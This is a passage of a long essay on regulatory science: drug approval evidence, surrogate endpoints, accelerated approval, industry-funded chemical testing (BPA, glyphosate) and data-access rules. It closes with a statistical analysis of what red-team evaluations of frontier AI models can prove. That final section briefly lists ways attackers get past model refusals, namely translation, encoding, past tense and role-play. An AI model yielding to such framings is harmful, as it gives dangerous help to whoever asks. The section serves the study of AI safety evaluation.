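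Much of the criticism was about how the two men had announced the policy. In Al-Faruque's report, Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, asked what data had driven the decision and whether anyone at the agency's main drug centre, or any patients or companies, had been involved. He called the announcement brave but precipitous, and noted that the FDA usually publishes draft guidance with such a change. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer centre for years, told the *Wall Street Journal* that he left in 2025 partly because of the policy and the way it became public. Harpreet Singh, a former FDA cancer official, objected to making policy "from a podium or from a manuscript or from a press release".

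These complaints also concern how the policy works in practice. Staff who review applications need to know what to ask for, and one think-tank head told BioSpace that only formal guidance or law would get every reviewer to apply the policy consistently. A policy that rests on an article is easy to undo, and Gibson Dunn warned companies that the FDA could reverse this one at any time without a formal process, even though a drug developer may need years to act on it.

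On 22 June 2026, FDA issued draft guidance as part of a government programme to speed up clinical research and bring more of it to the United States. *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes two ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary good trial with strong confirmatory evidence, which the agency generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials in a related disease or of a similar drug. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial and support it with the early research that any drug needs before a large trial begins. A highly persuasive trial would normally include many kinds of patients, measure an outcome as serious as death or irreversible harm, and find a convincing benefit.

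The draft is stricter than the article. Prasad and Makary had listed animal studies and laboratory science among the kinds of confirmatory evidence, but under the draft such early research will usually be enough only if the trial is exceptionally strong. The draft also follows the logic of the table, in that the FDA may demand a stricter cutoff if there was little reason to expect a drug to work, because the usual 1-in-40 risk of a false success may then be too high. The FDA may also relax the cutoff in some circumstances. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), another law firm's analysis, suggests that companies ask for examples of both, because the draft leaves open when either would apply.

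The public could comment on the draft until 22 September. Even a final version would be a recommendation that does not bind the agency. Makary had resigned on 12 May, and the FDA has had no permanent commissioner since, according to Inquisitr's *Sara Brenner to replace Kyle Diamantas as acting FDA commissioner* (2026). The policy has remained in place without Makary, who helped write it, but a future commissioner could change it.

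### Counting heartbeats instead of deaths

The number of trials matters less if they measure the wrong thing. Trials that wait for patients to recover or die can take years, so companies often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, a trial might measure tumour shrinkage instead of how long patients live, or blood sugar instead of complications of diabetes.

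A good surrogate endpoint saves time and sometimes lives. Prasad and Makary cite imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts. Deaths from the disease later fell sharply enough to show in national cancer statistics. But imatinib is well known because it worked, and the biological rationale for drugs to treat irregular heartbeats was equally plausible.

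A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Large studies had linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms, so it seemed that a drug that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. Several drugs did suppress them. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes what happened next, relying on a reconstruction by the philosopher Bennett Holman.

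The FDA and the manufacturers organised a conference to decide what evidence the drugs would need. The main question was whether trials had to count deaths or could count extra heartbeats, which was much cheaper. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist, led the expert panel and, with drug companies' support, set the agenda and framed the discussion. Most of the speakers favoured the companies' position. Critical researchers asked several times to debate whether suppressing extra beats prevented deaths, but Morganroth used his position to block the debate.

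The conference settled on extra beats as the measure, and the FDA accepted this, although several of its staff acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee any benefit to patients. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory that extra beats lead to sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed them suppressed. The companies then promoted the drugs widely by publishing the same study in several journals, paying for seminars, and giving selected cardiologists early experience with the drugs through small trials.

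In 1987, researchers at 27 centres began a trial that counted deaths. They randomly assigned 1,455 heart attack patients to take either a placebo or one of the drugs, encainide or flecainide. They stopped this part of the trial in April 1989, after following patients for an average of ten months.

| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 730 | 56 | 7.7% |
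| Placebo | 725 | 22 | 3.0% |

Patients on the drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo. A third drug, moricizine, soon produced similarly bad results.

The philosopher Jeremy Howick takes this as a warning against trusting biological reasoning over trials. Holman thinks he leaves out how doctors came to trust that reasoning. Experts had disagreed about the surrogate, but an industry-supported meeting made them appear to agree, which Leefmann calls "manufactured certainty". The two readings are compatible, because the theory was wrong and the meeting made it harder for people who suspected this to say so before the drugs were widely used. More trials measuring extra beats would not have revealed the error, because the drugs did suppress them.

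The FDA takes account of this danger in its 2026 draft guidance. It prefers trials that measure how patients feel, function or survive, and wants companies to justify any surrogate they use with scientific evidence. But Wang and colleagues report that most new cancer drugs approved between 2006 and 2023 relied on surrogates, and that fewer than a third had evidence of longer survival.

### Approval now, confirmation later

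Since 1992 the FDA has had a route called accelerated approval that lets companies rely on unvalidated surrogates. A company with a drug for a serious disease has to show an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. It usually also has to run a further trial after launch to confirm the benefit.

Writers disagree about where this bargain came from. Herder says the FDA invented it without instructions from Congress, under great pressure from people with AIDS, who were dying while they waited for drugs. Messner traces the ideas behind it to the 1960s and 1970s. Davis (2015), in *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care*, attributes regulators' lowering of standards for cancer drugs from the mid-1990s to the US Congress and the European Commission, which wanted their drug industries to compete better. Much of the disagreement disappears if one separates the bargain's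 invention from its later spread. Dying patients had good reason to accept a surrogate in 1992, but their case does not explain why regulators later accepted surrogates so widely for other diseases.

Accelerated approval depends on later trials to confirm that a drug works, but they often fail to do so. The FDA approved gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug, this way in 2000, but the confirmatory trial did not begin until 2004. Researchers stopped it early, after the drug had shown no benefit and its toxicity had killed some patients, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2010. Wang and colleagues found that later trials showed no benefit for about a quarter of the cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. Some confirmatory trials use the same surrogate measure as the original trial, so they add little evidence that the drug helps patients.

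Withdrawing a drug is also difficult. In 2011 the FDA revoked its approval of bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer, after a trial failed to show that women who took it lived longer. The agency had received more than 400 submissions from patients, families and others, and one official described the episode to Herder as "Armageddon". During the first 25 years of accelerated approval, only five of 93 cancer and blood-disease approvals ended in withdrawal. Another 16 withdrawals followed in about two years, after the system had come under more scrutiny.

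Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, brought most of that scrutiny. It removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee questioned whether the drug was effective. The committee had heard that the agency would not treat the reduction in amyloid as a surrogate for benefit, so its members had no reason to examine whether that reduction was a good surrogate.

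After the meeting, Alzheimer's patient groups held a "listening session" with the FDA's leaders. The head of the agency's new drugs office reported that patients would accept some uncertainty for a drug that might help. According to Herder, agency officials then planned, seemingly together with Biogen, to approve the drug on the basis of amyloid after all. The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 and gave Biogen until 2030 to complete the confirmatory trial. The drug initially cost $56,000 a year, and Biogen later withdrew it.

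The officials changed the question after the advisers had answered it, and the approval relied on a measurement the advisers never got to discuss. Overruling the advisers would have been a less serious problem. The law allows it, an agency can have good reasons for it, and it had happened with Relenza.

Herder does not think the company's influence explains everything, because patients were also pressing for the drug. Their wishes deserve weight, but patients who accept uncertainty because they expect a large benefit have not necessarily agreed to a small one. Davis cites a survey of 134 people with advanced cancer who had already had months of chemotherapy. While 88% said they would do it again, the typical patient wanted at least 18 months of extra life in return, and those with bowel cancer wanted 36. One review found that new biological drugs for advanced cancer added a median of two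 months.

Regulators sometimes openly consider a company's finances. The key study of eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, had only 12 patients and mainly measured a muscle protein. The FDA had turned down an earlier drug for the same disease after three randomised trials with 290 patients failed to show a clear benefit. All the scientific reviewers responsible for the clinical studies opposed eteplirsen. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's main drug centre, approved it in 2016 and argued, among other things, that its maker "needed to be capitalized" and might otherwise collapse before anyone learned whether the drug worked. The company then won approval for two related drugs based on the same protein measurement before it had confirmed that eteplirsen helped patients.

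Woodcock's worry had some basis, since a bankrupt company can't run trials. But if the FDA accepts it as a reason for approval, a company can win approval with weaker evidence because it is short of money, which has nothing to do with whether its drug works.

### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency has promised to finish its reviews within set times. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the FDA and industry negotiate its terms. Herder, who draws on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials, argues that the arrangement has turned the industry from one interested party among several into one of the agency's main clients.

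The deadlines make some kinds of work more urgent than others, though they don't determine what evidence reviewers accept. Woodcock described a "fire drill at the end of the review process", and another official said that an application for a promising new drug was likely to get priority over plans for a study after launch. Because a drug can enter the market before anyone has settled the details of its confirmatory trial, the FDA often leaves the design to the company and works out the rest in private later. Companies prefer this, according to one former director, because the agency publishes its approval letters.

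This helps explain why confirmatory trials are so often late. It is weaker evidence that deadlines lead reviewers to approve bad drugs, and the officials Herder interviewed said much more about neglected follow-up. Deadlines also serve a legitimate purpose, since a slow review keeps good drugs from patients as well as bad ones. Herder would keep the deadlines but pause the review deadline for an accelerated approval until the company and the FDA agree on the confirmatory trial's design.

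The need to renew the industry's fees on time also constrains Congress. In 2022 lawmakers added reforms of accelerated approval to the renewal bill, then dropped them so the bill would pass in time to keep the FDA from shutting down. Congress passed a version of the reforms that December as part of a general spending bill. That version requires the FDA to set the conditions for a confirmatory study by the day it approves the drug.

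### How regulators and companies shortened the cancer tests

Cancer can take decades to develop, so clinical trials are too short to show whether a drug causes it. Regulators therefore rely on animal studies. By the late 1970s the authorities in North America, Western Europe and Japan expected companies to give a new drug to both rats and mice for most of the animals' lives, usually 18 to 24 months, and look for tumours.

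In 1990 regulators and industry associations from the European Union, the United States and Japan set up the International Conference on Harmonisation to write common guidelines for drug testing. Its stated aim was to spare companies from repeating similar tests for different countries without making drugs less safe. Abraham and Ballinger (2012), in *Science, politics, and health in the brave new world*, point out that the three regions already had the same requirements for cancer testing, so there was nothing to harmonise. They interviewed 53 people in Europe and the United States to find out why the rules changed anyway.

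The industry and the European regulators wanted to drop the long mouse study, arguing that tumours in mice revealed nothing useful about the risk to humans. The FDA refused, because a substance that causes tumours in two species is more likely to be dangerous to a third. Under a 1997 compromise, a company could replace the long mouse study with a six-month test on mice genetically altered to develop cancer quickly, as long as it still ran the long study in rats. Nobody had yet shown that the new tests could reliably detect substances that cause cancer.

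The attempt to show this came afterwards, and industry ran it. About thirty companies, mostly drug makers, provided the core funding for the $35 million programme, and all nine members of its steering committee came from industry. The organisers did not consult the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization body that classifies carcinogens. A leading supporter of the programme justified this by calling the agency "political" rather than scientific, which is a clear example of boundary work.

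Only six of the 21 substances the organisers chose cause cancer in humans. The selection suited companies, whose main fear is that a harmless drug will fail a test. Regulators have at least as much reason to fear that a test will miss a drug that causes cancer. A former senior FDA scientist told Abraham and Ballinger that regulators would have chosen different substances, but that the agency went along with the selection.

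The new tests correctly cleared all the substances that cause no cancer in humans or rodents, and 82% of those that cause it only in rodents. They did worse on the six human carcinogens. Laboratories ran 32 tests on these, of which 17 (53%) correctly identified the substance as a carcinogen, nine wrongly cleared it and six were unclear. A British expert committee concluded that none of the new tests could replace the long mouse study. The FDA and its European counterpart nevertheless accepted the industry's favourable interpretation of the results.

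Six carcinogens are too few to establish how often the mouse tests would miss one. Companies also still had to run the long rat study, which would detect some of the carcinogens that the mouse tests missed. Research at the American institute that had developed many of the altered mice found that the two together did better than the mouse tests alone. The figure of 53% therefore does not mean that half of all dangerous drugs would have gone undetected, but it does mean that the programme had failed to show that the new tests were good enough at detecting carcinogens, the job that mattered most for public health.

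Companies then chose carefully among the new tests. They rarely used one type of mouse, which gave positive results for 60% of the drugs tested on it, and preferred another, known as p53, which seldom gave positive results. By the mid-2000s the FDA had received 17 applications with p53 results, 16 of them negative, and the European agency had received five, all negative. Yet most of the 16 drugs had caused tumours in the long rat study and given positive results in quick laboratory tests for genetic damage. An FDA regulator told Abraham and Ballinger that officials now thought the test was "not sensitive enough".

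From the mid-2000s both agencies recommended larger tests, with 25 animals of each sex at each dose instead of 15, and scientists increasingly proposed extending them from six months to nine. These changes reduced the cost saving that had made the tests attractive, which Abraham and Ballinger put at roughly $750,000 per drug. The time saved could be worth far more, because an extra year of sales under patent might bring in a billion dollars for a very successful drug.

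Officials and companies described this as learning, in which they tried a promising method together and corrected it when problems appeared. Abraham and Ballinger instead call it capture, followed by a recovery once the agencies' scientific reputations were at risk. Learning explains the correction well enough, but not why regulators adopted the tests before anyone had validated them or why they let the industry choose the substances. The FDA's early resistance doesn't fit a simple account of capture, and Abraham and Ballinger accept that the American agency was less captured than the European one. But the validation results had already raised doubts about missed carcinogens several years before the agencies asked for larger tests.

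## Which studies count when firms test their own chemicals?

Makers of pesticides and industrial chemicals, like drug companies, pay for most of the safety tests that regulators review. In most of the world, almost all the data behind pesticide rules come from unpublished studies by manufacturers or their contractors, according to *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* (Benbrook, Perry and colleagues, 2021). Company funding saves taxpayers the cost of testing, but a firm that has spent years developing a product has good reason to hope the tests find no harm.

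In the late 1970s, regulators adopted Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on records and procedure, to stop laboratories from faking data. GLP has been their main protection since then, and it now also influences how much weight they give to any study, including honest work by university scientists.

### A rule against faked data

In the 1970s Industrial Bio-Test was one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States. A federal inquiry into sloppy work at several such laboratories turned into a criminal investigation of Industrial Bio-Test. The EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests the laboratory had done, and the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved for use in the United States. In 1983 three men from the laboratory received prison sentences for doctoring data.

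*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008) blames the fraud on a lack of outside scrutiny. Contract laboratories' reports rarely went through peer review, and other scientists rarely tried to repeat the work.

The FDA's Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules date from 1978 and the EPA's from 1983. They require a laboratory to follow a written protocol, calibrate its equipment, meet standards for housing and feeding animals, archive its raw data and admit inspectors. The records must be complete enough for someone else to reconstruct the study.

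A laboratory can follow every Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rule and still use an outdated method or animals that barely respond to the chemical. The rules also don't require independence, so the manufacturer can pay for the study. Separate documents called test guidelines specify which effects to look for and how many animals to use. Regulators add a new measurement to these guidelines only after validating it, which means showing that laboratories can perform it reliably and that it is linked to real harm.

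GLP acquired a second purpose when members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed to accept one another's GLP studies. This spares companies from repeating tests and reduces the number of animals they use. McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich (2012), in *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, describe this mutual acceptance as a long-term aim of the system. The EPA's rules let it treat data produced without GLP as insufficient. University laboratories seldom follow GLP, which is expensive. When a company's study and a university's study disagree, an agency therefore has a convenient reason to prefer the company's without deciding which was better designed.

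### Bisphenol A

Bisphenol A (BPA) is used to make polycarbonate plastic and the resins that line food cans, and small amounts of it get into food. It acts like a weak oestrogen. Hormones can have effects at very low doses, so researchers wanted to know whether the traces in people's diets could affect development.

The European Food Safety Authority in 2006 and the FDA in a 2008 draft concluded that BPA was safe at the levels people consumed. Both agencies gave special weight to two GLP studies, one on rats and one on mice. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, paid for the studies, and Rochelle Tyl directed them at RTI, a research institute in North Carolina.

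These were very large experiments. The rat study used more than 8,000 animals over three generations, and each study tested six doses of BPA. Neither found any effect on reproduction or development at doses up to 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, compared with a human intake of roughly 0.001 to 0.003 milligrams.

On the other side, vom Saal and Myers (2010), in *Good Laboratory Practices Are Not Synonymous with Good Scientific Practices*, count more than 200 government-funded animal studies that reported effects at low doses. The reported effects included altered behaviour and precancerous changes in the prostate and mammary glands. A panel of 38 experts had also reviewed about 700 articles and disagreed with the agencies' conclusions. Myers and colleagues say the agencies discounted such work mainly because it had not followed GLP.

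Myers and colleagues' main complaint about Tyl's mouse study is that the animals hardly responded to oestrogen. To check that an experiment can detect an effect, researchers often give some animals a substance known to cause it, called a positive control. Tyl's team used the natural hormone oestradiol, at about 80 to 220 micrograms per kilogram a day. BPA is typically about 1,000 times weaker, so Myers and colleagues calculated that these mice would not react to less than 10 to 100 milligrams of it, thousands of times what people take in. Another laboratory had reported early puberty in the same strain at 0.02 micrograms of a synthetic oestrogen and 20 micrograms of BPA.

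Tyl (2009) replied in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* that she had chosen the high dose because it produced the fullest range of effects. A tenth of that dose was enough to enlarge the uterus in young mice. Her animals had also eaten the hormone, as people eat BPA, and she said that none of the studies her critics cited had given animals oestradiol by mouth. This answers part of the criticism, but if BPA is 1,000 times weaker than oestradiol, a response to about 10 micrograms of oestradiol still corresponds to about 10 milligrams of BPA.

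The two sides also disagreed about what to measure. Tyl's team weighed organs, examined tissue under the microscope and recorded the age of puberty. Myers and colleagues objected that these methods dated from the 1950s and that the mouse study did not look at behaviour. Tyl answered that academic studies often use few animals and measure early changes that nobody has traced to disease. Regulators need to know whether a change matters, but if they wait for validation, they will miss new kinds of harm for years.

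Each side also had reasons to discount the other's results. Two laboratories had failed to repeat vom Saal's finding that tiny doses of BPA enlarged the prostates of mice. Myers and colleagues pointed out that the positive control, the drug DES, had not produced the effect in those experiments either, and a government panel rejected both studies as unusable. Tyl replied that nobody had reproduced the effect of low doses of DES on the prostate, but her critics cited a paper that they said had done so.

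GLP's defenders had a good argument about access to the data. Becker, Janus and colleagues wrote *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments* (2009) on behalf of industry associations, including the one that had funded Tyl. They noted that an agency can inspect all the records of a GLP study and redo the analysis, while a journal article rarely includes its raw data and the reviewers seldom see them. McCarty and colleagues, who are consultants, add that journals prefer to publish toxicity studies that find an effect. They also recall a celebrated paper on hormone-disrupting chemicals that influenced policy before it was retracted, and that the government later judged fraudulent.

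An audit can't make an insensitive test sensitive, but it can establish what happened in a laboratory, which would have been useful in the dispute over Tyl's mice. Their prostates weighed over 70 milligrams, compared with about 40 in other laboratories, so critics suspected that technicians had included other tissue. Tyl said that her figures were within the published range and that prostates grow with age. But she gave the animals' age as about 14 weeks in her paper, 24 at an FDA hearing and 18 in her 2009 reply. Vom Saal and Myers called for experts to review the original data, which would be possible only because GLP requires laboratories to keep them.

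Both sides conceded more than the tone of their letters suggests. Myers and colleagues wanted to keep GLP for industry studies. In *Good Laboratory Practices* (2010), Becker, Janus and colleagues agreed that authors should disclose their funding and that agencies should weigh all studies, whether or not they followed GLP. Industry funding cannot explain every negative result, since Tyl cites a GLP study in rats, paid for by the Japanese health ministry, that also found no effect at low doses.

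American agencies later tried to settle the matter with a joint programme that, according to the *NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, linked academic research with guideline testing. After results began to appear in 2018, the FDA interpreted the main study as support for BPA's safety, while several academic teams reported effects at the lowest dose. The European authority changed its position in 2023, cutting the daily intake it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000 because of a change in immune cells that academic researchers had measured in mice. Germany's risk assessment institute objected that nobody had shown this change to be harmful, much as Tyl had argued about other measurements.

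### Glyphosate

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto developed and Bayer now sells. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The EPA concluded the same year that it was "not likely" to be, and published a detailed evaluation in 2016.

In *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, Benbrook (2019) compared the evidence on whether glyphosate damages DNA, one way a chemical can cause cancer. He counted the tests that either body had cited.

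| Substance tested | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate alone | 52 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Weedkillers containing glyphosate | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 (75%) |

The EPA relied mostly on company tests, while IARC relied mostly on published ones. Of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables, 83 were positive. The EPA's analysis included only 51 of those 118 tests.

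Benbrook has been a paid expert witness for people suing Monsanto, but the gap is too large to be explained by how he counted. Still, it doesn't prove that companies hid anything. More than half of their tests looked for mutations in bacteria, a method with limited sensitivity, and most dated from the 1980s and 1990s. The published tests were generally newer and looked for other kinds of damage. Journals' preference for positive findings may also have raised the share of positives among them. Benbrook counts a test as positive if even one dose gave a statistically significant result, so some of the positives may be due to chance.

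Both IARC and the European assessors used company studies as evidence on tumours in animals. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, who worked on the European assessment, found only one published long-term study of pure glyphosate in rats (*Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, 2017). IARC therefore needed the company studies, but its rules limited it to summaries that other agencies had published. The European assessors had the full reports, and five more studies that they considered valid but that IARC had left out because they weren't public.

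The two bodies were also answering different questions. IARC identifies hazards, meaning things that can cause cancer under some circumstances, even if the danger at normal exposure is very low. The EPA assessed the risk from the traces of glyphosate that legal farm use leaves in food. It gave little attention to workers who spray the product by hand, whose exposure can be much higher. Most of its evidence concerned pure glyphosate, but the products people spray always contain other ingredients. FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate* reports that the editors of the journal that published Benbrook's paper considered both kinds of exposure relevant.

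This explains much of the disagreement with the EPA, but less of the disagreement with Europe. The European assessors also classified the hazard, using criteria similar to IARC's, but did not find enough evidence to call glyphosate a carcinogen. They read the same studies of farmers and pesticide users as IARC but gave them less weight. Some of those studies linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. European regulators aren't always more lenient than IARC. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that the European Union and IARC had both assessed, and found that the European Union had classified 14 more strictly and 11 less strictly.

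Outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because companies had left many of the studies unpublished. *Glyphosate, Roundup and the Failures of Regulatory Assessment* (Novotny, 2022), which is fiercely critical of the regulators, quotes the European Chemicals Agency as saying that the law "requires us to work with unpublished studies". When members of the European Parliament asked to see some of them, the food safety authority refused to release them to protect the companies' commercial interests, but a European court overturned the refusal.

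### The review that Monsanto helped to write

Unpublished studies can reach the public through a review article. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, who concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. The review became one of the most cited papers on glyphosate.

In 2017 a lawsuit revealed internal Monsanto emails. In one, an employee suggested saving money on a new paper "by us doing the writing" while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names", and added that the company had handled a 2000 review of glyphosate's safety the same way. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that researchers and policymakers went on citing the review uncritically. The journal retracted the review in November 2025,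 after the scholars Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes formally asked it to. The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had sent him a complaint before.

Van den Berg retracted the article mainly because Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write it without being named as authors. The named authors may also have received undisclosed payments from the company, according to Nestle's (2026) summary of his notice. He also objected that, although other studies existed, their conclusion on cancer was "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" (quoted in U.S. Right to Know, *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*). Bayer replied that the article's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions.

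The retraction does not show that Monsanto's data were wrong. In a July 2026 editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and many other toxicologists (2026) called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert was one of the consultants who had compared GLP with peer review. Still, neither method could have revealed who wrote the review, because GLP covers only laboratory work and the journal's reviewers had no way of knowing.

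The EPA's new assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the retracted article, an agency spokesman told The New Lede (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). He said the agency had considered more than 6,000 studies and expected to publish a draft in 2026.

By then the political pressure was coming from glyphosate's opponents. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had campaigned against the chemical for years. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in Monsanto's favour, which angered Kennedy's supporters (Parker 2026, *Monsanto SCOTUS Win Ignites MAHA Revolt Over Glyphosate*). In September the EPA and Kennedy's department announced a plan to widen the evidence for the assessment. The EPA now expects to finish the assessment in early 2027 (Neeley 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*).

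In November the National Institutes of Health, part of Kennedy's department, released three analyses of glyphosate. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) welcomed them as evidence of a link. The blog post *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (Health Nerd, 2026) argued that they contained no new data and gave little support for a link. Environmental health advocates and some researchers thought the analyses could still add to the pressure on the EPA, according to SEJ's *Federal Scientists Flag New Cancer Concerns With Common Herbicide* (2026). If the agency does change its position, it will matter whether it did so because of new results or because of a new health secretary.

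### When the raw data have to be public

The EPA's experience shows that requiring raw data to be published can keep good evidence out, even though it seems an obvious remedy for much of this.

In 1993 Harvard researchers published a study that followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. After accounting for smoking and other differences, they found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this work when it set limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it declined to publish the data and instead gave access to the Health Effects Institute, a research body funded jointly by the EPA and car makers. The institute's independent team reanalysed the data and in 2000 largely confirmed the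 findings.

This did not satisfy the critics, who called such research "secret science". The House of Representatives passed several bills to stop the EPA from using studies whose data were not public, but none became law. In April 2018, EPA head Scott Pruitt proposed a similar rule. For major regulations, the EPA would have to make public the data behind the key studies of how harm rises with dose, unless the agency's head granted an exemption. Supporters said that people who bear the cost of a regulation should be able to check the science behind it. But the rule would have most affected studies of people's health, because medical records can identify patients even without their names. The EPA could have excluded a well-conducted study for this reason, even if outsiders had already checked it in confidence.

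The EPA took a different view of public data when defending its conclusion on glyphosate. In a 2019 document that Bayer quotes on its website, the agency called its evaluation "more robust" than IARC's, saying that IARC considered only publicly available research. The two positions concerned different legal procedures. An agency can reasonably use confidential studies that its own staff have inspected, but the same reasoning would support using the Harvard study, which independent experts had inspected.

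The final version of Pruitt's rule, in January 2021, was milder. It required the EPA to give more weight to studies whose data others could check, and allowed for restricted access to sensitive records. A federal court struck it down within a month. President Trump revived part of the idea in May 2025 with an order on "gold standard science", which requires agencies to publish the data behind influential findings, with exceptions for personal and confidential business information. The EPA also uses the phrase "gold standard science" for its new assessment of glyphosate, a chemical it last judged largely on unpublished company studies.

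## What can tests of a frontier model establish?

Two people with all the raw data can still disagree about what a test proves. Suppose a lab sends a model 520 randomly chosen dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. A model that answers 1 in 100 such requests harmfully would have a 0.5% chance of passing this test, but one that answers 1 in 1,000 harmfully would have a 59% chance. Passing is therefore good evidence against frequent failures but poor evidence against rare ones, which matter when the requests involve weapons that could kill thousands.

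### How many clean trials are enough?

If a model gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, its chance of giving none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If all *n* trials are clean, meaning none produces a harmful answer, the upper bound on *p* with 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 520 clean trials, the bound is about 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174 requests. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same figure. A lab needs about 30,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to 1 in 10,000. Over a million dangerous requests, a model would give about 5,700 harmful answers at the first bound and 100 at the second.

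The number 520 comes from AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests. AdvBench is one of eight test sets examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, July 2026), a paper on evaluations in which testers play the attacker and try to provoke harmful answers. The largest set it examined had 2,100 questions, enough for a bound of 1 in 701.

Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in families of 25, a correlation of just 0.1 between answers in the same family means that 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

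What a lab counts also matters. For Claude 2, Anthropic's testers put 328 prompts to the model five times each and reported that four had produced a harmful response. That is 1.2% of the prompts, and one of the four attacks worked about half the time. The model card did not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, which is the figure users would want because they receive responses.

Running more trials, even without a single failure, doesn't help if the prompts differ from what people will really send. A model that refused every dangerous request in English but answered one in five of the same requests in Welsh would pass 520 English trials or 30,000, and neither test would reveal the failure. Attackers look for such gaps, and have got past refusals by translating a request, encoding it, putting it in the past tense or presenting it as role-play.

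Kaur compared two public test sets with 9,089 messages people sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of those people were not trying to do harm, and a good test of attacks should differ from ordinary conversation. A fairer comparison would need a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

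### A clean test against a single failure

Kaur disagrees with critics who have concluded that safety benchmarks are close to worthless, and tries to work out when a clean test is better evidence than a single failure. Kaur imagines two models, one of which gives harmful answers twice as often as the other, and asks which one a given result is more likely to have come from. The table gives the results for 520 trials.

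| Harm rate of the more dangerous model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14 times likelier from the safer model | 7 times likelier from the safer model |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times likelier from the safer model | 1.8 times likelier from the safer model |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times likelier from the safer model | 1.5 times likelier from the more dangerous model |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times likelier from the safer model | 1.9 times likelier from the more dangerous model |

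A clean test is stronger evidence than a single failure when the harm rate is above roughly 1 in 750. Below that rate, a single failure is stronger, and for rare harms a clean test provides almost no information. For common harms, even a single failure counts in the model's favour. A model that fails once in 100 requests should fail about five times in 520, so one failure is better than expected.

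A failure is much better evidence of whether a model can do something at all than of how often it will. If a model has once written a working recipe for a nerve agent, and the testers can reproduce the result, it has the ability. Clean trials can never show as conclusively that a model lacks an ability. One counterexample therefore does more damage to a lab's claim that a capability is absent than to a claim that its safeguards usually work.

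The number of trials needed also depends on how bad the reader thinks each mistake would be and how likely they already think each model is. Suppose a reader starts out thinking the two models are equally likely, and considers releasing the dangerous one 100 times as bad as delaying the safe one. By Kaur's formula, this reader should want 915 clean trials if the dangerous model's harm rate is 1 in 100, and about 92,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. A reader who considers releasing the dangerous model only ten times as bad needs half as many. A reader who keeps the 100-to-1 ratio but starts out 90% sure that the model is the safer one also needs roughly half as many. A lab and its critics can easily differ on both points, and they can't use the test results to settle either disagreement.

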